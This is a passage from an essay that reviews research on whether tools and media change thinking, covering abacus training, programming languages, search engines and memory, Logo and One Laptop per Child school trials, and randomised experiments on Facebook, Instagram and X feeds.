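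The Roman-like system was easier to learn. People who had seen it chose correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the Arabic-like system. On numbers they had never seen, the scores were 85 and 76 per cent, so both groups had learned more than a sequence. These results are consistent with the analysis of multiplication, because nobody had to multiply. They show that calling a notation "better" requires saying what it is better for, and they may help to explain why people went on using Roman numerals for so long.

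The abacus is a better test of what remains when the tool is gone. In Japan, some children practise on a real abacus for years until they can calculate by imagining the beads. Giyoo Hatano and Keiko Osawa studied such experts in 1983. The experts remembered fewer digits if they had to do a visual task before recalling them, whereas other people had more trouble after a verbal one. *The Effects of Mental Abacus Expertise on Working Memory* (Lo and Andrews, 2022) interprets this as a sign that experts hold numbers as pictures and other people hold them as words. These experts had internalised a medium in Kay's sense, and it had changed how they handled numbers even without an abacus.

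The change seems to be confined to numbers. Lo and Andrews compared 79 Japanese abacus experts with untrained Japanese and Australian university students. The experts did better only on tasks that involved arithmetic, and showed no general advantage in working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. However, most of the experts were about eleven years old, so those who matched the university students may well have had unusually good memories for their age.

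David Barner and colleagues avoided that problem with a randomised trial. They followed about 200 children at a school in India for three years. Half had abacus lessons and the rest had extra lessons in ordinary mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but not at tests of spatial memory or other general abilities. Like the Vai readers in Liberia, these children improved at the skills they had practised.

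### Programming languages

Programmers have argued for decades about static typing. In a statically typed language, the programmer declares what kind of data each part of a program accepts, and the computer checks this before the program runs. For example, it reports an error if the code adds a customer's name to a price. In a dynamically typed language, the mistake may not appear until that code runs, such as when a customer places an order.

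The German computer scientist Stefan Hanenberg tested whether static type checks save programmers time. In 2010 he reported an experiment in which 49 students each spent about 27 hours learning and using a language he had invented for the purpose. Half used a version with static types. They were no faster overall, and they were slower on one part of the work. But they were writing a fairly small program from scratch, and supporters of static types mostly recommend them for large programs that many people maintain.

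In 2014 Hanenberg and colleagues had 33 people work on existing code in Java, which has static types, and in a similar language without them. The declared types helped people to use unfamiliar, undocumented code and to find places where a program used the wrong kind of data, but not to fix mistakes in its logic. This is what we would expect if programmers consult the types as labels while they work. The experiment gives no reason to think that programmers who are used to static types reason more carefully without them.

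A much larger study, published by Baishakhi Ray and colleagues in 2014, examined finished software from 729 projects in 17 languages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They identified repairs by searching the descriptions of about 1.5 million changes for words such as "bug" and "fix". Eleven of the languages were associated with more or fewer defects than average, and languages with static types did slightly better. Even in the original analysis, the choice of language explained very little of the variation in defects between projects.

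In 2019 Emery Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data and found serious errors. Many files that the original study had counted as TypeScript programs were translations of menus and messages, which had the same file extension. The keyword search had also counted many changes that were not bug fixes. After corrections, only four languages had a statistically significant association with defects, and the effects were tiny. Ray and her colleagues disputed the criticism. But even a perfect count could not isolate the effect of the language, because programmers choose a language to suit the project. An operating system and a shopping website would have different numbers of bugs even if they were written in the same language.

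None of these studies tests Dijkstra's claim about BASIC. To test it, a researcher would have to randomly assign beginners to different first languages, teach them all the same second language and then follow them for years. Nobody appears to have done this, and nobody has shown that a first language has a lasting effect on a programmer's mind. Whether learning to program improves other kinds of thinking is a separate question, which researchers have studied in schools that taught Logo.

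The closest thing to a test of whether a first programming language has lasting effects is a study that David Weintrop and Uri Wilensky published in 2019. In it, 90 high school students began programming by fitting coloured blocks together on a screen, by typing text, or with a mixture of the two. After five weeks, the students who used blocks were ahead. Everyone then learned Java, and ten weeks later the difference had disappeared. The study lasted only a few months and none of the students used BASIC, but it suggests that a second language can quickly make up for differences in the first.

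Programmers' old habits do cause trouble for a while. In 2020 Nischal Shrestha and colleagues read 450 questions posted online about 18 languages, and found many mistakes that came from programmers assuming a new language worked like one they already knew. Such mistakes don't mean that a programmer is unfit to use the new language. Dijkstra's wording was also too strong, since Linus Torvalds, who wrote the first version of the Linux operating system, learned BASIC as a child on his grandfather's computer.

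### Search engines and memory

The most famous experiments on search engines appeared in "Google Effects on Memory", which Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in *Science* in 2011. Wegner had earlier proposed that couples and colleagues share the work of remembering, so that one knows the birthdays and the other knows where the insurance papers are. The three psychologists suggested that people now treat the internet as this kind of partner.

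In one experiment, volunteers typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain." Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be saved recalled fewer of them afterward, roughly a fifth compared with a little under a third. Telling people in advance to remember the statements made no clear difference. In another experiment, the computer showed volunteers which folder each statement had gone into, and they remembered the folders better than the statements.

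Neither experiment involved a search engine, so the name "Google effect" is rather misleading. The experiments show that people make less effort to memorise something they expect to find again, which is different from having a worse memory. Someone who leaves her shopping list at home may forget the eggs, but she could have memorised the list if she had known she would be without it.

In another of the 2011 experiments, volunteers answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared. After hard questions they were slower when the word was "Google" or "Yahoo", supposedly because they were already thinking of looking up the answers. In 2018 a large team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including this one, with larger samples. Thirteen gave a similar result, but this one did not. The team did not repeat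 the experiments on saving and erasing, so its work does not show that the whole Google effect failed to replicate, as people sometimes say.

Other researchers have found the saving effect again under certain conditions. In 2021 Joyce Schooler and Benjamin Storm reported that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information if they had reason to trust the computer to save it. Saving can also help people remember other material. In 2015 Storm and Sean Stone found that people who saved one list of words before studying another remembered more of the second list, presumably because they no longer had to keep the first in mind. This is the benefit Whitehead described, and it too depended on the saving being reliable.

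Some evidence suggests that using a search engine has an effect that outlasts the search, at least by a few minutes. In 2017 Storm, Stone and Aaron Benjamin had one group answer difficult questions with Google and another from memory. Both groups then got easier questions and could use Google if they wished. The people who had just used it were more likely to use it again, even for questions they could probably have answered unaided. Their memories were presumably no worse than before, but they consulted them less. If this became a habit over years, it might weaken a skill through lack of practice, as Kay feared with his "information cars", but an hour-long experiment can't show whether that happens.

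In 2024 Chen Gong and Yang Yang pooled studies of Google effects and found that heavy searching was associated with people's search habits, the mental effort they made and how highly they rated their own knowledge. The associations were stronger for phones than for computers. These outcomes are quite different, so an average across them does not measure how much memory anyone has lost.

Jared Benge and Michael Scullin looked for lasting harm in a larger review, published in 2025, of 57 studies covering more than 411,000 older adults. The studies concerned computers, phones and the internet in general. People who used these technologies had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment. If the devices were gradually ruining memory, one would expect higher odds, although people whose memory is failing may also give up using them. Benge and Scullin adjusted for education and income where they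 could, but most of these people were already middle-aged when search engines appeared, so they had learned to remember things without them.

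## School trials of Logo and One Laptop per Child

Kay wanted children to grow up with a computer they could program. Schools have come closer to trying that than laboratory tests, which last an hour or two. Many schools taught the programming language Logo in the 1980s, and from 2007 several countries gave pupils small laptops modelled partly on Kay's Dynabook.

### Logo and the turtle

Wally Feurzeig, Seymour Papert and Cynthia Solomon developed Logo in the late 1960s, and Kay visited one of their early school tests in 1968. Papert, a mathematician, had worked with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva for five years before joining MIT. Logo's best-known feature is the "turtle", a small robot or a triangle on a screen that draws a line as it moves. FORWARD 50 moves it fifty steps and RIGHT 90 turns it 90 degrees to the right, so REPEAT 4 [FORWARD 50 RIGHT 90] draws a square.

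Suppose a girl wants to draw a triangle with equal sides. She knows that its angles are 60 degrees, so she types REPEAT 3 [FORWARD 50 RIGHT 60] and gets half a hexagon. If she walks the route herself to find her mistake, she may notice that the turtle has to turn through the outside angle at each corner, which is 120 degrees. Three turns of 120 make 360, and so do the square's four turns of 90, because the turtle goes round once in both cases.

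In *Mindstorms*, Papert (1980) expected Logo to teach children much more than geometry. He thought that children who teach a computer to do something have to examine how they do it themselves, and so "embark on an exploration about how they themselves think". They would learn to break a problem into parts and to see an error as something to fix, not something to be ashamed of. He expected most of this to happen without a curriculum, much as a child learns French by spending a year in France.

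Education Week (1983) reported that the Lamplighter School in Dallas had adopted Logo but would not formally study its effects, because a control group would have to go without computers.

### Planning the classroom chores

Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, psychologists at Bank Street College of Education in New York, tested whether learning to program in Logo improves planning. They chose planning because programmers have to plan and because Feurzeig and his colleagues had listed it among the skills that programming should improve. *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (Pea and Kurland, 1984) describes two experiments at a private school in Manhattan.

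In the first, 32 children looked at a map of a classroom and planned the shortest route for one person to do six chores, such as watering the plants, washing the tables and pushing in the chairs. Finishing each chore before starting the next wastes a lot of walking. A good plan groups tasks by place, so that the person washes each table and pushes in its chairs on the same visit. Half the children were in classes where pupils spent about 30 hours learning Logo that year. Everyone's plans improved with practice and older children planned better, but the Logo pupils did not do significantly better than the others.

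This experiment was too small to settle much. On the last plan of the second session, the younger Logo pupils averaged 86 points for efficiency and the younger controls 67, but each group had only eight children. The Logo pupils had also been ahead four months earlier, by 70 points to 47. Pea and Kurland had picked children who had already spent a lot of time on Logo, so these pupils may have differed from the controls to begin with.

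The second experiment, a year later, was better because the researchers chose the children at random from Logo and non-Logo classes and made the task much more like programming. Each child directed a one-armed robot with commands such as "walk to the shelf" and "pick up the sponge", and the computer rejected any command the robot couldn't carry out. Each child made three plans. The third plan took the robot an average of about 1,162 seconds for the 32 Logo pupils and 1,135 seconds for the 32 others. The best possible plan took 900 seconds, and adults who had never programmed averaged 979.

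The Logo pupils' plans were slightly slower, though chance could easily explain the gap. A rough calculation from the averages and the spread of the scores suggests that any true benefit was probably no larger than 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil up about 12 places in a class of 100. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The Logo pupils were also no more likely to check their plans or to improve an earlier plan bit by bit, as someone debugging a program would.

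Older students did not do much better. Kurland, Pea and colleagues (1986), in *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills*, followed high school students for a year and found that many still had only a rudimentary grasp of programming after two years of lessons. Their programming experience did not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. Since many had learned so little programming, this is weak evidence about what fluent programmers would gain.

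### Papert's charge of technocentrism

Papert (1987), in *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, argued that Pea had asked the wrong question. He coined "technocentrism", by analogy with Piaget's idea of the egocentric young child, for the habit of treating a machine as the cause of whatever happens around it. He pointed out that whether wood makes a good house depends on the carpenter. He thought Pea had tested Logo as if it were a drug with a fixed effect. A blood pressure drug probably doesn't work if hospital patients take it and their blood pressure stays the same, but a fertility drug hasn't necessarily failed if patients who take it in hospital have no babies.

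Papert saw Logo as part of a classroom's culture. His example was George Franz, a science teacher in New York whose pupils built clocks out of whatever they liked, including sand, pendulums and Logo programs. Some pupils who had resisted learning about variables asked for them once their clocks needed them. Papert also objected that many children don't plan when they program. They try something, look at the result and adjust, which some of them found a relief from the planning that school demanded everywhere else.

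The last point is a fair criticism of using planning as the only test, although Feurzeig, one of Logo's creators, had invited that test. The broader complaint is less fair to Pea and Kurland. In 1984 they had written that they saw no inherent limit to Logo as a way to develop thinking, and that a lack of teaching most likely explained their results. Pea rejected the charge of technocentrism later in 1987, in "The Aims of Software Criticism", published in the same journal. According to Ames's *Hackers, Computers, and Cooperation* (2018), he argued that any path towards greater skill that another person helps to arrange is a kind of curriculum, and that promises of results without a curriculum had set teachers up for disappointment.

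Papert and Pea both thought that the people around the computer were decisive. Papert believed he had said so in 1980, but Pea was right that he hadn't. *Mindstorms* praised learning that happens "without being taught", and teachers had taken this literally.

Papert's reply may have left his claim untestable. He was right that failures are weaker evidence than successes when nobody knows which conditions are necessary. But his appeal to culture has the same weakness as Kay's appeal to fluency, because if the only sign of the right culture is that Logo worked, no result could count against his claim. He also praised an experiment at Kent State University in which children who used Logo improved on several tests of thinking, although it was the kind of experiment he criticised. It had the same basic design as Pea's and, as Ames notes, compared nine six-year-olds with nine others.

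A randomised trial can study a school that is changing altogether. Papert believed that an experiment has to change one thing and keep everything else constant, which would make it useless for this purpose, but the groups in a randomised trial need to be alike only at the start. After that, the Logo schools can change their lessons, their timetable and the way teachers talk to parents, and the trial tests the whole package. Papert's claim is testable in this form if its supporters say in advance what the package includes. However, such a trial wouldn't show how much of any benefit came from the computers, which Kay's argument depends on.

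Ten years later Papert still objected to the conclusion that Logo had failed. In T.H.E. Journal's *Educational Computing* (1997), he compared his early critics to people who dismissed the Wright brothers because their first flight was so short. He now drew a different lesson from the first trials, that introducing a single idea will not transform a school that otherwise stays the same.

### Teaching for transfer

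If teaching was what was missing, children should do better when a teacher shows them how an idea from programming applies elsewhere. In 1988 David Klahr and Sharon Carver reported teaching children a fixed method for debugging Logo programs. The children learned to describe exactly how the result differed from what they wanted, guess what kind of mistake would cause that, and work out where in the program it must be. Afterwards they were better at finding errors in written directions, such as those for arranging furniture or following a route. The study was small, and correcting a list of directions is rather like correcting a program. The skill still transferred to a similar task, as the Vai letter-writers' skill did to explaining a game.

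Douglas Clements, one of the Kent State researchers, later randomly assigned 48 eight- and nine-year-olds to 26 weeks of Logo or to a control group. In *Metacomponential Development in a Logo Programming Environment* he reported that the Logo group did better in an interview that tested how children direct their own problem solving. He attributed the difference partly to how explicit the teaching was. Planning seemed to benefit less than other skills, which fits Pea and Kurland's results.

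Explicit teaching doesn't always carry over to other kinds of thinking. In *Benefits of Teaching Design Skills before Teaching Logo Computer Programming*, Anne Fay and Richard Mayer taught some students general design principles, such as dividing a procedure into parts and reusing them, in plain English before they began Logo. These students later wrote shorter and more flexible programs, but generally did no better on tests of planning or spatial thinking. Programming had not noticeably improved the rest of their thinking.

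The results may also depend on who does the teaching. Researchers at Edinburgh University got good results from Logo when they worked with a few pupils themselves, but Ames reports that the benefits disappeared once ordinary teachers took over.

### Near and far transfer

Dozens of small experiments gave conflicting results, so it helps to pool them. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) combined 105 studies with 9,139 participants. It distinguished near transfer (to tests of programming skill) from far transfer (to everything else). The table gives the average advantage of people who had learned to program, in standard deviations.

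| Skill tested | Average advantage |
|---|---|
| Programming (near transfer) | 0.75 |
| All other skills (far transfer) | 0.47 |
| Creative thinking | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 |
| Awareness and control of one's own thinking | 0.44 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 |
| School achievement in other subjects | 0.28 |
| Literacy | −0.02 |

Near transfer in this sense is not very surprising, since it mostly means that people who take programming lessons learn to program. The figure for far transfer looks impressive, since an effect of that size would move an average pupil up about 18 places.

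Most of that advantage depends on the comparison group. The far-transfer effect was 0.64 when the control group got no special lessons, but only 0.15, or about six places, when it got some other kind of teaching. Children who join a programming project get a new activity, extra attention and often an enthusiastic researcher. A control group with its own lessons gets some of these too, so the lower figure is a much better guide to what programming itself adds. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished ones, so even 0.15 may be somewhat too high.

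Scherer and colleagues found no evidence that longer courses had larger effects, which weakens the argument that Pea and Kurland's pupils needed more than 30 hours. But the average course lasted only 25 hours, and the longest lasted 120. Children spend far more time than that learning to read, so none of these studies tested the fluency Kay had in mind.

Later reviews are broadly consistent with this one. *A meta-analysis of teaching and learning computer programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Viveros, 2020) found that working with physical objects such as robots helps people considerably in learning to program, a point in favour of the original floor turtle. In 2024 Chiara Montuori and colleagues pooled studies of coding lessons for children and found the largest benefits for problem solving, smaller ones for planning, and the smallest for working memory and the ability to suppress a hasty response.

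Some recent trials did find better planning. In 2020 Barbara Arfé and colleagues reported that Italian six-year-olds who spent about eight hours on coding games over a month improved on the Tower of London, a puzzle much like the Tower of Hanoi. In many coding games, children plan a sequence of moves to get a character through a maze, so the puzzle tested a skill close to the one they had practised.

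The largest test of transfer to a school subject took place in about 110 primary schools in England. Over two years, pupils aged 9 to 11 in half the schools learned mathematics partly by programming in Scratch, a descendant of Logo in which children fit together coloured blocks. The lessons made the links to mathematics explicit. In 2018, Mark Boylan and colleagues reported a gain of 0.15 standard deviations in computational thinking after the first year, but no difference in national mathematics test scores at the end of the second. Many teachers had skipped much of the second year's material to prepare pupils for that test.

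### One Laptop per Child in Peru

Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, announced One Laptop per Child in 2005. He and Papert had put computers with Logo into classrooms in Senegal in 1982, and the project later claimed this experiment as a precursor. Its laptop, the XO, was small and tough, with a screen readable in sunlight, and could link wirelessly to other XOs nearby, much as in Kay's cartoon of the two children on the grass. It came with several programming environments, including Etoys, which Kay's group had designed. The founders wanted children to own the machines and take them home, and Negroponte thought they would learn a great deal without much help from teachers.

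Peru bought over 800,000 XOs, more than any other country. Julian Cristia and colleagues evaluated the programme in 318 rural primary schools, where the schools that got laptops first had been chosen randomly. They published their first results in 2012 and a revised version in 2017. After about 15 months, schools with the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others. Scores in mathematics and language were practically the same in both groups.

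The researchers also gave the children three general tests: completing a pattern of shapes, matching symbols to digits at speed, and thinking of as many words as they could. Children in the laptop schools scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. The 2012 paper equated this with four to six months of normal development, but the 2017 version called the evidence inconclusive.

Records on the laptops showed that nearly half of the children's use was of standard programs such as the word processor, the calculator and the drawing program. Much of the rest was games and music, and programming accounted for about 5 per cent. Hardly any of the schools had internet access, and only about 40 per cent of pupils took their laptops home, partly because families feared having to pay for a lost or broken one. Because the children hardly ever programmed, any gain in their general reasoning is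 unlikely to have come from learning to "write" the medium in Kay's sense.

Another trial tested whether children would teach themselves with an XO at home. In 2015 Diether Beuermann and colleagues reported on a lottery that gave the laptops to primary school pupils in Lima. The winners learned to use the XO, but did no better at school or on cognitive tests.

Papert had always said that the real effects might take many years to appear. "Laptops in the Long Run", the 2025 follow-up in rural Peru by Santiago Cueto, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, used official records from 531 schools to track pupils for about a decade. Those whose schools had received laptops were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to go to university, and did no better academically in secondary school. There was some evidence that they moved up through the grades more slowly. They had better computer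 skills but not better cognitive skills, so the small early cognitive advantage had either faded or never existed.

### Did any school deliver Kay's medium?

Supporters of Kay can reply that the Peru trial tested only the delivery of hardware. Teachers were supposed to get about 40 hours of training, which is very little for people who had mostly never used a computer. The follow-up found that the teachers' digital skills did not improve. Kay had raised this problem before the trial, warning in *Scientific American* in 1991 that putting a piano in every classroom would not give children music if their teachers couldn't play.

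Schools also tend to turn a new medium into something familiar. *Exploratory Software, Exploratory Cultures?* (Hoyles, 1995) traced this through the history of Logo in three countries. Papert described one school that taught Logo as an orderly sequence of topics and sat pupils with their backs to the teacher, so that they had to turn away from their screens to listen.

The defence is therefore good for Peru, where children barely programmed, and reasonable for the high school students who had learned so little. It is less convincing for Bank Street, where teachers had extensive training, each class had six computers for about 25 pupils, and the teachers gave regular lessons in the second year. It is also less convincing for Paraguay, where a local charity put a trainer in every school that received laptops. Morgan Ames's book about that project, *The Charisma Machine* (2019), describes children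 who mostly used the laptops for music, videos and games. The few who became keen programmers usually had a parent or teacher who encouraged them.

A medium that changes thinking only with rare teachers and unusually interested children could still be valuable to those children. But while the defence preserves Kay's claim about thinking, it weakens his claim about society. He wrote about the thought patterns of an entire civilisation, and ordinary schools would have to be able to produce a change on that scale.

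### A trial that could settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign schools to three groups. The first group's pupils would program for several hours a week from about age eight to twelve, with teachers who were fluent in programming and pointed out how the ideas applied elsewhere. The second group would spend the same number of hours on the same ideas, taught equally well, but with paper, games and Kay's stick in the sand. The third would carry on as usual. If the first two groups did equally well and both did better than the third, the ideas and the teaching would explain the gains. There would be evidence for an effect of the medium itself only if the first group did better than the second.

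The researchers would have to define fluency before they started, for instance as the ability to write a working simulation of a spreading disease without help, including from an AI assistant. They would also have to compare everyone in each group, not only the pupils who became fluent, because those pupils would probably have been better at reasoning to begin with. The reasoning tests should look nothing like programs, and the researchers should repeat them when the pupils are about eighteen.

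Such a trial would need roughly 700 pupils per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, if it assigned pupils individually. Assigning whole schools would require more pupils, because results from pupils at the same school are not independent. If 15 per cent of the variation in scores is between schools, and the researchers test 25 pupils in each, they need about 130 schools per group. Testing pupils at the start as well would reduce that number. Peru's evaluation covered 531 schools, so a trial of this size is possible, though finding enough fluent teachers for 130 schools would be harder.

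## Randomised changes to social media software

Social media companies can run much larger trials than schools can. Software on Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. A company can change that software for a few thousand randomly chosen users while everyone else keeps the old version. Both groups still use the same platform and have much the same friends, so if their opinions diverge, the cause is the design and not social media in general. Kay blamed designers for particular decisions, and these experiments test such decisions one at a time.

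Most randomised changes to social media software concern the feed, the list of posts a user scrolls through. A chronological feed puts the newest post at the top and normally includes only accounts the user follows. An algorithmic feed ranks posts, largely by how likely the user is to react to them, and may add posts by strangers.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design experiments on consenting users. From late September to late December, the political scientist Andrew Guess and his colleagues gave a random group chronological feeds and left the others with Meta's algorithm. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

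People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms, but they didn't necessarily use their phones less. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the wider project, says in Marketplace's *Virality algorithms and echo chambers* that the Facebook group used Instagram more and the Instagram group used TikTok more.

Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the chronological feed on Facebook contained over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but only about half as much uncivil content. Yet the two groups did not come to differ significantly in political knowledge, turnout, views on policy or affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

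Guess's team also removed reshared posts (those passed on from someone else) from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. These people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Their opinions stayed the same, but they knew less about recent events. Guess explained that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the loss of knowledge was clear among the participants but may not apply to all Facebook users.

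Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular fear of echo chambers in a study of 23,377 Facebook users. For a random subset, they demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. On a typical day these users saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 for the other users, but they were more likely to react to the ones they saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move an average person about five places in a ranking of 100 people.

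Tucker and his co-leader, Talia Stroud, said in UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that they did not know why attitudes had not changed. Three months may have been too short, people had already used the platforms for years, and they also got information elsewhere. Nyhan and colleagues add that only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw on Facebook was about politics. Even a large change to a feed may therefore have little effect on the political information someone receives, especially in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

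### Meta's emergency measures

During the study, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election, meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess's paper on chronological feeds had not reported these changes, although they altered the feed that it used for comparison.

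Using other data from Meta, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after election day. Guess and his colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had already cut the algorithm's figure by 24 per cent, it would normally be 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. The ordinary algorithm would then still show less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference would shrink by nearly half.

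That calculation is rough, because Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, whereas Guess's team counted posts by anyone with at least two reports for misinformation. False stories may also have surged after the election, in which case the measures did more than the 24 per cent suggests. The criticism also applies, less directly, to the results on attitudes. For over half of the three months, the study compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, so we can't learn much from it about Meta's algorithm in an ordinary year.

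The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no obligation to register changes to its software. Meta could not block publication, and Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous. Iyer reports that Wagner also said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. No one can repeat the work now. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, notes that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, so the published results describe a product that no longer exists.

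### Reranking hostile posts on X

Later researchers worked without a platform's cooperation. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's X feed and rearranged it before it appeared. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a new title.

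A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with four or more counted as hostile. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. The changes lasted a week in the summer of 2024, during another presidential campaign. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship.

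Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both results only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, but reassuringly they point in opposite directions, as the researchers predicted. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw extra ones. These effects on emotion had disappeared by the time people were surveyed after the experiment.

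Participants saw an average of about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile by this definition. The reduction cut about 15 of those and the increase added only about 4, yet feelings changed by similar amounts. People may react more strongly to extra hostility than to its absence, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

The changes in affective polarisation were only about two degrees on a hundred-degree scale, which Piccardi and colleagues equate with about three years of its long-term growth in the United States. They did not test whether the effect lasted. Reposts, likes and time on the platform did not change significantly, so a company might be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much business.

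### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments could only take the algorithm away, because nearly everyone already had it. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 4,965 American users, about a quarter of whom had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers paid participants to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. This switched the algorithm on for some people, switched it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they already used.

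Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Among people who had started with a chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who got the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who didn't. They also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and had a lower opinion of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all these opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seemed to shift, and Democrats hardly at all. Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02, which could easily be chance. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

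The algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. It also favoured conservative posts. An algorithm with the opposite slant might have moved people to the left, so the result applies to one company's ranking at one time, not to algorithmic ranking in general.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. Suppose it shows a woman a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she then goes back to a chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed includes everyone she follows. Among people who started with a chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who were switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who weren't.

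This is a good explanation, but the experiment did not fully test it. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again during the study. People who had chosen a chronological feed were also older, better educated and more interested in news than other users. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish to be in control, could have affected both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one.

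### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform and year | Change | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | Fewer like-minded sources | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
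| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on | More conservative on current issues |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm off | None detected |

Whether a team switched the algorithm on or off explains part of this pattern. Both teams that switched it off found no effect, while the team that switched it on found one. If people keep following accounts they found through an algorithm, an experiment that only removes the algorithm will underestimate its effect.

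But that can't explain the echo-chamber experiment, in which Nyhan's team demoted sources that people had already chosen to follow and still found no change. The platform probably matters more there. About half the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier's team collected were political, compared with 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw. Reordering a feed therefore affects more political posts on X than on Facebook, where it mostly moves family photographs and jokes.

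The choice of outcome also matters. People had held their party loyalties for years, but in 2023 many were still forming a view of the Trump investigations. Piccardi's team changed feelings about the other party, while X's own algorithm did not, perhaps because the team selected the posts most likely to affect those feelings. A chronological feed changes hundreds of posts without regard to hostility, and some of their effects may cancel out.

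### Paying people to leave Facebook

Other experiments took people off the platform entirely. Before the 2018 congressional elections, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. In "The Welfare Effects of Social Media" (2020), they reported that this freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. Those who deactivated their accounts knew less about the news, held less polarised views on policy and said they were slightly happier.

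A much larger experiment followed two years later as part of the Meta project. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the others $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks.

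Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of real news events by about 0.1 standard deviations. It may also have made them better at spotting false stories and slightly reduced votes for Trump, but neither result met the researchers' standard for significance. People signed fewer online petitions and posted less about politics, but were just as likely to vote. Views on policy did not become less polarised this time, possibly because a presidential campaign reaches people through many other channels.

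Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant either. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that it has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so even this tiny change equals about a year and a half of growth. Piccardi's team expressed its results in years, which can make a small effect sound large.

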